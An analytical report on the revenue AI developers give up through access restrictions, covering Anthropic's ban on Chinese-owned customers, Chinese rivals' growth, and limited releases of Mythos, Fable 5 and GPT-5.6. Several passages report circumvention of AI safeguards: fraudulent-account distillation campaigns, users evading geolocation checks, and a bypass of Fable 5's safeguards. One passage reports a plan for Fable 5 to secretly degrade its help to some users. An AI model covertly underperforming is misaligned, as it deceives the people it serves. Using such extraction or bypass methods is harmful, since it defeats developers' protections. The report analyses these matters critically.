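The first column is a share of revenue, which can be much lower than the share of use that continues. Suppose 1,000 engineers would each have used $3,000 of Claude a year through their employer's API account. After the ban, each pays $1,200 a year for a personal subscription and uses Claude as much as before. Anthropic's annual revenue from them falls from $3 million to $1.2 million, so the ban costs it $1.8 million a year without achieving its purpose of reducing their use.

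Resale has a similar effect, because the reseller keeps its markup and may share one subscription among several people. If they use it heavily, the computing can cost Anthropic more than the subscription brings in, so closing the account would raise Anthropic's profit. Corporate accounts like those Ant reportedly provided are more likely to bring in close to the full price.

The prospectus's estimate of about $2 billion in revenue from rule-breaking customers suggests that a large share of the banned sales could have continued. The portion that came from Chinese-owned businesses is not public, but if it was a third, they paid Anthropic about $670 million in the first nine months of 2026. Had they kept the 2 to 6 percent share of revenue that the executive's figure implied, they would have spent between $660 million and $2 billion over the same period. On these assumptions, between a third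 and all of their spending continued. The comparison is rough because the rule-breakers also include people inside China, whom Anthropic did not allow to use Claude even before the ownership rule.

Successful enforcement increases the lost revenue even if the rule stays the same. If banned customers wanted to spend $300 million a year on Claude and half of that spending continued despite the ban, Anthropic was losing $150 million a year. If it then blocked most of the workarounds and only a tenth of the spending continued, it would lose $270 million a year. The increase could be greater, since customers who stayed on Claude after September 2025 had probably increased their use of it, as other customers did. A good part of the ban's cost may fall in the second half of 2026 and later, well after Amodei described the revenue as already forgone.

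### Offers to former OpenAI and Claude customers

After OpenAI's emails of June 2024, Chinese suppliers had about two weeks to recruit the developers it was about to block. Alibaba and Zhipu, a Beijing start-up backed by Tencent, posted notices urging them to switch, Bloomberg reported. According to CoinGeek, Alibaba's cloud business promised free tokens, cheaper subscriptions and help moving to its Qwen-plus model, while Baidu offered help getting started and enough extra tokens for its Ernie model to match what developers had with OpenAI. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and charge for use.) CoinGeek also reported that Zhipu announced a "Special Migration Program" and said its GLM models matched OpenAI's whole range of products.

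Zhipu did much the same for Claude's customers on September 5, 2025, the day after Anthropic announced its ban. Zhipu had built its API to accept requests in Claude's format. Developers could therefore switch to its GLM-4.5 model by changing the web address their software sent requests to, according to Telecomlive's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). This spared them much of the rewriting and retesting that is often the most troublesome part of changing suppliers.

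Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Zhipu's offer included 20 million free tokens and three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier. Deep News' *Zhipu Launches Special Migration Plan for Claude Users* reports that Zhipu priced its monthly coding packages at one-seventh of Claude's. These are a competitor's advertising claims, and they don't show how many customers accepted the offer. Customers who switched could also switch back easily, since the change takes one line of code. A developer could also send routine work to Zhipu's GLM and save difficult problems for a Claude account obtained some other way.

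### Revenue at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its accounts are public. It filed its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* as Knowledge Atlas Technology and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) as Z.AI. The table shows its revenue from cloud services, the part of its business that competes most directly with Claude's API and subscriptions. The figure for the second half of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus the first half's.

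| Period | Zhipu's cloud revenue in yuan | In dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 48.5 million | $7 million |
| First half of 2025 | 29.1 million | $4 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 161.3 million | $23 million |
| First half of 2026 | 825.2 million | $123 million |

OpenAI's block took effect in July 2024, but its effect is hard to see in Zhipu's cloud revenue, which was only a fifth higher in the first half of 2025 than in an average half of 2024. If the block brought Zhipu many customers, they did not pay it very much. Alibaba and Baidu may have taken most of the displaced developers, and free tokens do not produce revenue. Competition among Chinese suppliers also often leads to price wars, according to China Daily (2026).

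Zhipu's cloud revenue rose five and a half times in the half-year that included Anthropic's ban, and another five times in the next half-year, when Anthropic introduced no comparable ban. The timing of the first rise makes the ban look more promising as an explanation, and the ban could have sent customers to Zhipu gradually, particularly as enforcement tightened. But growth this steady suggests a cause that was at work throughout.

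Zhipu attributes the growth to better models, which customers used for longer and more complex tasks. It has an interest in crediting its own engineers rather than a competitor's decision to leave, but its prices offer some independent support. Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter while request volume rose by 400 percent. By August the average price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Customers who had come only for low prices would have bought less. However, customers without an alternative would also have paid more, so the price rises do not rule out an effect from the ban.

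Zhipu's low prices also mean that its revenue may understate how much Anthropic lost when customers switched. Bloomberg Law's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China's First AI IPO* (2025) reported in December, three months after the ban, that Zhipu's developer tools were earning more than $14 million a year in recurring revenue. If all of those customers had come from Claude and were paying a seventh of the old price for the same use, Anthropic would have lost $98 million a year. That is about the bottom of the executive's range, so Zhipu's revenue alone does not rule out a substantial loss to Anthropic.

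But many of these customers cannot have switched because they lost access to Claude. Zhipu sells its coding plan worldwide, mostly in countries where Anthropic's rules do not exclude the average developer. The plan had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of the annual results. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the platform as a whole had 2.9 million users in January 2026, 15 percent of them paying. It had more than 7.4 million users by late August. Zhipu does not seem to have published how many came from Claude or OpenAI.

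Revenue at MiniMax, another Chinese developer with shares in Hong Kong, rose from $30.4 million in the first half of 2025 to $116.6 million a year later (MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026)). The part of that revenue that includes API sales to businesses rose eightfold to $73.9 million, which The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* links to demand for cheaper models.

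Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, faster than that part of MiniMax's business and about half as fast as Zhipu's cloud sales. All three companies were selling in a rapidly growing market, and demand for software that writes code grew especially fast. Zhipu's cloud revenue was still less than 1 percent of Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026. Better and cheaper models and a growing market can account for most of the Chinese suppliers' growth, and the restrictions probably added a little.

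### The argument that restrictions strengthen competitors

Commentators began arguing that restrictions help Chinese developers as soon as OpenAI's block took effect. In *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2024) argued that OpenAI had given up a large market. Zhang wrote that this would let Chinese developers speed up their research and would encourage start-ups to choose Chinese models, but conceded that the block would hurt some start-ups that had built products on OpenAI's API.

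Lo (2026) makes a similar argument about customers outside China in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*. Lo argues that cutting non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models draws the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives, which anyone can download and run. The American government imposed that restriction in June 2026, but customers have the same reason to look elsewhere when a developer refuses them.

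The full argument needs four premises:

1. Refused customers move to Chinese suppliers instead of finding a workaround or buying from another American developer.
2. Their payments, or the feedback from their use, help those suppliers build better models.
3. The suppliers improve more than they would have without the restriction.
4. The improved suppliers then win business from American developers in places where no restriction applies.

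Liang and Hu (2025), in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, argue that the ban failed to hold Chinese developers back. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that the ban helped them.

The usual reply is that the strongest American models had no equal substitute, so refused customers lost something valuable and Chinese suppliers gained only the customers willing to accept a weaker model.

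Many refused customers did not move entirely to Chinese suppliers. Ant and ByteDance staff kept using Claude, and OpenAI and Google sell to the Singapore units of large Chinese companies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). Zhipu says that nine of China's ten largest internet companies now use GLM in their products, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent adopted GLM-5 within a day of its release. But none of them can have spent very much with Zhipu in 2025, because no customer provided more than 10 percent of its revenue that year, or about $10 million.

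Customers' payments financed little of Zhipu's research. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 203 million yuan of gross profit from cloud services and spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development. Even if every cloud customer had come from Claude, the gross profit from them would have covered less than a tenth of that spending. Zhipu relied far more on investors, who put about 4.5 billion yuan into its share offering in January. Customers diverted from Claude may still have helped indirectly, because fast growth makes it easier to raise money from investors.

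Zhipu more plausibly benefits from these customers' feedback than from their money. It says it uses customers' real work as a source of tasks and data for training later models, and a programmer who used to rely on Claude would bring the kind of difficult work it wants. But Zhipu has millions of other users to learn from, and it does not separate out what it learns from customers who switched from American developers.

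Showing that Chinese suppliers improved more than they would have anyway is even harder. The best evidence for this is the study of the 2007 American export rule, which did not concern AI models. The Chinese firms that raised their research spending after that rule could not replace the restricted goods as easily as a customer can switch AI models by changing a web address, so they had a stronger reason to develop their own.

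A shortage of computing power also limits how much a supplier can gain from extra customers. Zhipu said demand had exceeded its supply since February 2026. Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that American export controls and rising demand were making computing resources a growing constraint, and that the company was considering designing its own chip. A supplier with full data centres can serve a former Claude customer only by making someone else wait. The added demand may let the supplier charge more, but it does not add much to how much it sells.

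There is good evidence that Chinese developers are winning business where no restriction applies. Airbnb and Uber, both American companies, have acknowledged using Chinese AI internally, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. In August 2026, Zhipu anonymously released a cheap new model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, and within a week it was the most used model there. Buyers who did not know who had made the model cannot have chosen it out of resentment at an American ban. KrASIA's headline connects the rise in American use to the government's June restrictions, but the article also describes soaring fees for American models, and neither Airbnb nor Uber falls under Anthropic's ownership rule.

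The reply about substitutes was strong when Anthropic introduced its ban. ByteDance develops its own models and could have bought GLM at a fraction of Claude's price, yet it reportedly paid for its engineers to use Claude against Anthropic's wishes. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported in June 2026 that many users in China considered Claude the most capable AI assistant in the world and thought it worth the trouble of getting access. Both cases suggest that Claude was hard to replace.

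The gap has since narrowed, at least for some kinds of work. Fortune (2026) judged in June that DeepSeek's V4 model was roughly level with Anthropic and OpenAI models released that February and March, which put it a few months behind. By August, a Zhipu model had outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of computer security skills, but it still trailed both on ExploitGym, a related test.

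If Chinese models continue to catch up, banned companies will have less reason to use workarounds. Leakage (sales that continue despite the ban) would then fall and diversion (customers switching to other models) would rise. Anthropic would keep less of these companies' money, and the ban would put them at less of a disadvantage. But more of them would have left for a cheaper model even without a ban, so Anthropic could not count their business as revenue forgone.

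## Losses chosen, losses ordered and losses that serve the seller

Amodei presented the revenue Anthropic lost under its ownership rule as evidence of the company's good faith. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives up revenue by turning away customers offers better evidence that it takes the dangers of its models seriously than one that only says so.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The developer really lost the money.
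2. It chose to lose it.
3. It did not expect an equal commercial return.
4. Its purpose was safety.

If all four conditions hold, a developer that cared only about profit would not have done the same thing. Such a developer would have restricted access if a government ordered it to or if the restriction paid for itself. If the purpose was something other than safety, the restriction shows that the developer cares about more than money, but not that it cares about safety.

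A restriction is weaker evidence of a developer's commitment to safety when it also serves the developer's commercial interests. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed to safety or to care only about profit. A committed developer has an 80 percent chance of adopting a certain restriction, and a profit-seeker has a 20 percent chance. If the developer adopts it, the observer should raise the probability that the developer is committed from 50 percent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent. But if the restriction also keeps competitors from copying the product, a profit-seeker might have a 60 percent chance of adopting it. The probability of commitment then rises only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent. If the law requires both kinds of developer to adopt the restriction, the probability stays at 50 percent.

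Anthropic's ownership rule meets the first premise because, even after generous allowances for leakage, the company loses tens of millions of dollars a year. The case for OpenAI's 2024 block is weaker. It is harder to judge whether each loss was chosen, what it brought in return and what purpose it served. Three releases of advanced models in 2026 help distinguish chosen losses from ordered ones.

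### Mythos Preview: a limit Anthropic chose

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability could help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

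Anthropic gave vetted access to selected organisations through *Project Glasswing*. They included the launch partners, which were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and six others, and more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). No one else could use the model, whatever their nationality or ownership.

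Anthropic seems to have made this decision freely. It states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models. There is also no sign that the government demanded it. Anthropic says it began working closely with officials on what became the June executive order about two weeks after the announcement.

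No one has published an estimate of the sales Anthropic gave up. It released Fable 5, a model of similar ability with stronger safeguards, on June 9, so the general public waited 63 days. Judging by its second-quarter total, Anthropic's revenue over that time was roughly $8 billion. Willison quotes billing data from Ramp, a company that issues credit cards to businesses, that ranks Fable 5 third among Anthropic's models by spending in July, behind a model with 8.3 percent of spending. If Mythos Preview had taken 8.3 percent of Anthropic's sales from its first day, customers would have spent about $670 million on it over the 63 days.

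But most of those customers presumably bought other Claude models instead. If three quarters of the $670 million reached Anthropic that way, it gave up about $170 million. Even that may be too high, because Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as Fable 5, and many customers would have found it too expensive. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing and other participants, which is a cost rather than forgone revenue. At the company's average of 48 cents of computing per dollar of sales, the full amount would cost about $48 million to provide.

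On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release, yet it released Fable 5 a week later. The company says it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. Still, the June 2 announcement would have led customers to expect a longer wait for a comparable model.

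### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order from the Commerce Department

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. On June 12, a government export control directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

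The Commerce Department had barred foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models. The document checks it had introduced in April would not have solved the problem quickly, because only some users had gone through them, and many of those could have shown a driving licence, which does not establish citizenship. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

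On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days off the market.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much choice the company had beforehand. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. White House adviser David Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard about a threat to national security.

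If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a chance to accept the loss voluntarily. That need not mean it was careless, since a developer that sees no danger has no safety reason to stop selling. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and it later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. But the loss that followed is not evidence of commitment, because Anthropic opposed the order and complied only when it had to.

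The lost sales were probably modest. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion in July. At a rate of $60 billion, it would have taken in about $3 billion over 18 days, and 8.3 percent of that is roughly $250 million. If three quarters of that $250 million moved to other Claude models, the company lost about $60 million.

The effect on profit could have been smaller still, or even positive at first. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that the models were expensive to run and that AI companies often subsidise their most powerful models at launch. Anthropic had planned to give paying subscribers Fable 5 for two weeks before charging them extra, and more than half of the suspension fell within those two weeks.

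A larger loss could have come from customers who no longer trusted the supply. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." FutureSearch cut its estimate of Anthropic's chance of pricing its share offering before May 21, 2027, from about 88 percent to 78 percent, mainly because the company would have to disclose the order to investors. But by August, the analysts and investors cited in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* thought political uncertainty mattered less to customers than price and performance. Customers had also been slower to adopt Fable 5 than earlier leading models, which suggests many had not missed it badly in June.

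### GPT-5.6: a request from the White House

OpenAI's case falls between the other two. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

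The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies and covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest. Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected anything this strict. Everyone else, American or foreign, had to wait until July 9.

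OpenAI's decision to limit the GPT‑5.6 Sol preview was formally voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was acting at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and cited the June 2 executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

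In practice, refusing would have been risky. When Altman addressed his staff, Anthropic's newest models had been offline for 12 days with no public date for their return. An administration official had said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A profit-seeking company could easily have concluded that two weeks of cooperation would cost it less revenue than an order of unknown length. Altman gave much the same reason, telling staff that cooperating was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

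The consequences of refusing a restriction are a useful test of how voluntary it is. Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale in April without breaking any known rule, but it could not lawfully have kept selling Fable 5 to foreigners after June 12. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it might have had to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI published no estimate of its loss either. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 percent during part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, and that the GPT-5.6 launch boosted sales. That is an increase of about $10.4 billion in annualised revenue. If the launch caused all of it and would otherwise have happened 13 days earlier, the delay cost OpenAI about $370 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because sales might have grown for other reasons and OpenAI was already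 considering a staggered launch.

| Model | Who could not buy it | Time off general sale | Who decided | Rough estimate of lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Everyone except approved partners | 63 days until Fable 5 | Anthropic | $670 million, or $170 million if customers spent three quarters of it on other Claude models |
| Fable 5 | Foreign nationals under the order, all customers in practice | About 18 days | Commerce Department | $250 million, or $60 million on the same assumption |
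| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 approved companies | 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | At most about $370 million |

Anthropic's ownership rule, like its restriction on Mythos Preview, was a free choice. No law required it, and OpenAI's continued sales to the Singapore units of Chinese companies show that a developer could lawfully do otherwise. OpenAI also chose to impose its 2024 block, though the government was considering stricter rules at the time.

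### What Anthropic gains by refusing a copier

A restriction that a developer chooses freely may still be good for business, most clearly because it can hinder distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the developer's model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

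Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure they used. In some cases, it says, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

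Four months later, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated June 10. It said that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither Freifeld's report nor Anthropic's February post includes a reply from the other three companies. Anthropic's post describes its evidence but does not reproduce the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

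If the accusations are correct, these were bad customers. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $1.3 million if each answer was 2,000 tokens long, or $6.5 million if each was 10,000. Long inputs could add to that, but Fable 5 did not exist yet, and the models MiniMax could use were cheaper.

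MiniMax took in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026 from the part of its business that includes API sales. If copying Claude helped MiniMax win just 9 percent of that revenue, about $6.7 million, from Anthropic, then Anthropic lost more in six months than it could have earned from the whole copying campaign. The loss would probably be larger, because a customer who spends $1 on a cheaper model may have stopped spending several dollars on Claude.

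Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the leading developers spend tens of billions of dollars on models that Chinese companies then distil into cheap alternatives. Investors have reason to worry, because a developer that loses its advantage so quickly might never recover its costs. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so developers have to rely heavily on their own rules and detection.

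However, blocking a copier pays only if the block works. Alibaba's alleged copying campaign began more than seven months after Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary requests, and that such networks replace each banned account with a new one. The ownership rule makes this access a breach of contract and raises the copier's costs by forcing it to hide, but it doesn't prevent copying.

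The breadth of the ownership rule is also hard to explain by distillation alone. A developer worried only about copying could refuse AI companies and keep selling to Chinese-owned carmakers, banks and games studios. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to train competing models, and it could have enforced that clause without losing so many other buyers. It might have preferred a simple rule because a copier can pose as a games studio, but a company focused on profit would probably have looked for a narrower rule before giving up hundreds of millions of dollars.

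### Political favour and scarce machines

A developer can also give up revenue in the hope of political goodwill. Anthropic was campaigning for export controls when it adopted the ownership rule, and it later cited the lost revenue in its dispute with the Pentagon. If Anthropic expected goodwill in exchange, it did not get it. The government blacklisted the company in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that in June Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of the building "forever".

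The argument from accepted losses depends on what Anthropic expected in September 2025 rather than what it received, and no public document shows what it expected. But Anthropic badly damaged its standing in Washington by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a company mainly interested in winning favour would have been unlikely to refuse them.

OpenAI benefited more clearly from cooperating. It launched GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after the preview began, and it avoided a legal order. Anthropic also moved toward cooperation after its own models returned to the market, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing. Those commitments cost money, but Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to make them because its best product had just been taken off the market.

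A developer may also limit a new model because it lacks computing capacity. If Anthropic did not have enough machines to serve Mythos Preview to the public in April, keeping it from general sale cost the company little. There is some evidence of a shortage. Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits when it arranged to rent capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so a lack of capacity had probably been restricting customers before then. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it.

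But a shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the terms of the limited release. A company with too few machines can raise the price until demand matches its capacity, and it has no reason to care what buyers do with the model. Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software, limited them to cybersecurity work and gave much of the usage away. It may also have been short of capacity, in which case it gave up less revenue by restricting access for safety than it seems.

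Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Thompson has some sympathy for people who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing, but accepts that Mythos was better at finding security flaws and that the cautious release was justified.

As a condition of using Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had previously promised not to keep any. Anthropic says this helps it detect attempts to bypass the safeguards and "carries real costs for us with customers". Thompson notes that the data would be extremely valuable for improving the models and suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on it, although the company has said it will not. If it does, the policy will have been an investment rather than a loss accepted for safety.

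### Catastrophe, national advantage and copying

Developers use the word "safety" or "security" for at least three aims. They may want to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as an attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon. They may want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Or they may want to stop other companies from copying their models, as any manufacturer protects its trade secrets. The table shows which of these aims the companies cited in their announcements.

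| Announcement | Catastrophic misuse | National advantage | Protection from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | In part, as military and intelligence use | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's post on distillation, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Yes, alongside the government's request | No | No |

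Anthropic gave the narrowest reason for limiting Mythos Preview, which was its fear that attackers would use the model. It restricted everyone it had not approved, including American companies that posed no threat to America's lead, so the restriction fits the aim of preventing misuse better than it fits the other two.

Anthropic's ownership rule addressed more than military and intelligence use. The company also objected to competition from Chinese companies that used Claude, and it wanted AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests". Preserving a country's lead is a different goal from making AI safe, though readers who think America should win the competition will approve of it.

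Anthropic connects the two aims in its post on distillation. It argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a foreign developer could offer dangerous abilities without them. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, no government can recall it. On this view, preventing copying protects Anthropic's business, America's lead and the public.

The connection is plausible, but it depends on several conditions. The restriction has to slow the copier down, the copied model has to be capable enough to cause serious harm, and its maker has to omit safeguards that would have prevented the harm. A further argument, that America's lead makes AI safer, also requires the leading companies to use their extra time for caution. Anthropic's lost revenue doesn't show that any of these conditions hold. For the ownership rule, leakage already makes the first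 one less likely to hold.

Anthropic's aims became especially hard to separate when it launched Fable 5. According to the model's system card, as quoted by Thompson, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help developing a leading AI model. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic said it feared that other developers would build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. But those developers are Anthropic's competitors, and the measure would have hampered them while leaving Anthropic free to use its own model. After criticism, the company switched to passing these requests openly to a weaker model.

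Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, but he finds it remarkable that each resulting policy "happens to be great for business". That weakens the case for treating the policies as evidence, because even a sincere company will often notice safety arguments that suit its business sooner than those that don't. An observer therefore learns most from losses that a profit motive does not explain.

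### Whether a mixed motive cancels the cost

The best reply for the developers is that almost nobody gives up money for a single reason. Someone who leaves a well-paid job at a tobacco company may also want a shorter commute, but they have still given up the salary. Similarly, Anthropic could have wanted both to keep out foreign spies and to hinder copiers, and it would still have given up the sales.

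When a restriction also brings a commercial return, it makes sense to subtract that return from the loss rather than dismiss the loss altogether. Suppose a restriction costs a developer $300 million a year in revenue, half of which would have been gross profit. If the developer expects to save $50 million a year by keeping out copiers and gain another $20 million from political goodwill, it still gives up $80 million a year in profit. A company that cared only about profit would not do that knowingly. If the expected return were $150 million or more, there would be no sacrifice, however sincere the developer was.

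The reply doesn't show why the developer gave up the revenue. If Anthropic knowingly gave up $80 million a year under its ownership rule, it might have done so to prevent a catastrophe or to help the United States compete with China, and the loss would be evidence for either motive. Telling them apart would require a case where the two aims conflict, such as a dangerous model that the American government wants released quickly or a safe one that it wants withheld from a rival.

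The restriction on Mythos Preview comes closer to such a case than the ownership rule does, because Anthropic also refused American buyers who wanted the model for ordinary work. That refusal is better evidence of a commitment to preventing misuse, even though Anthropic has never given a figure for the sales it gave up.

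## Whether rivals adopted the same restrictions

The effect of refusing a customer depends partly on whether the developer's competitors also refuse. If they do, the customer has to settle for a weaker model or evade the rules. If they don't, the refusal may do little more than move revenue from one American company to another.

Matching a restriction means adopting it after another developer has. A competitor with the same restriction did not necessarily copy it. For example, Anthropic's terms for Google's cloud limited Claude to supported regions in March 2024, some months before OpenAI began blocking traffic from China. A competitor that doesn't match a restriction might still refuse particular customers case by case, or do nothing. It might also profit from the restriction by selling to the customers the first developer turned away.

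### Six companies and three rules

The table shows six American companies' restrictions as of early December 2026. OpenAI's row comes from its own terms and help pages, while the rows for Google and Microsoft rely more on what those companies have said and whom they supply. A company marked "Unclear" may still have a rule. The table leaves out sales of Claude by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which resell it under Anthropic's rules.

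| Company | Location rule | Ownership rule | Identity verification | Response to Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; its API list omits mainland China and Hong Kong | No general rule | Yes, for some models and features | Acted case by case, and sold to some excluded customers |
| Google | Sells by market, including Singapore and Hong Kong | None that kept out the Singapore units of three large Chinese groups | Unclear | Sold to excluded customers |
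| Microsoft | Sells OpenAI's models to businesses in mainland China, but stopped selling to individuals in 2024 | None that kept out ByteDance | Asked Chinese applicants for company details or a work email in 2024; now unclear | Sold to excluded customers |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

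OpenAI left China off its list of supported countries in 2022, too early for its location rule to be a response to Anthropic. In December 2026 it still warned that it may block or suspend accounts used from unsupported countries. Microsoft could have matched OpenAI's block in 2024 but instead recruited the displaced customers. Its migration guide directed them to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

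Identity verification is the restriction most likely to have been copied from a rival. Anthropic began checking documents a year after OpenAI, but it also had its own reason to do so, because businesses in China were getting round its ban. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced the checks, though the co-founder was unsure of the cause. If Anthropic was following OpenAI's example, it gave up little revenue by doing so, because document checks probably drive away few customers.

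The January 2026 version of xAI's business terms uses an ownership test to widen access. Companies that control a customer, or that the customer controls, can place orders under the same agreement, and holding 50 percent of the votes counts as control. This makes ordering easier for corporate groups, but it doesn't settle whether xAI refuses Chinese-owned groups under some other rule.

Meta is a special case because it has released many of its models as files that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta can't refuse requests made to those copies, so access restrictions matter only for the services it runs itself.

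### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Anthropic had barred subsidiaries like these ten months earlier.

The sales were legal because, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains, American export controls target specific entities and locations rather than the technology itself, and Singapore is not a restricted location. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* points out that a unit registered there can therefore sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen cannot. American rules restricted access to a few of the most advanced models but did not bar Chinese-headquartered companies from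 using American AI in general.

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have disclosed what the three groups paid. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell how much revenue the two developers earned by keeping these customers.

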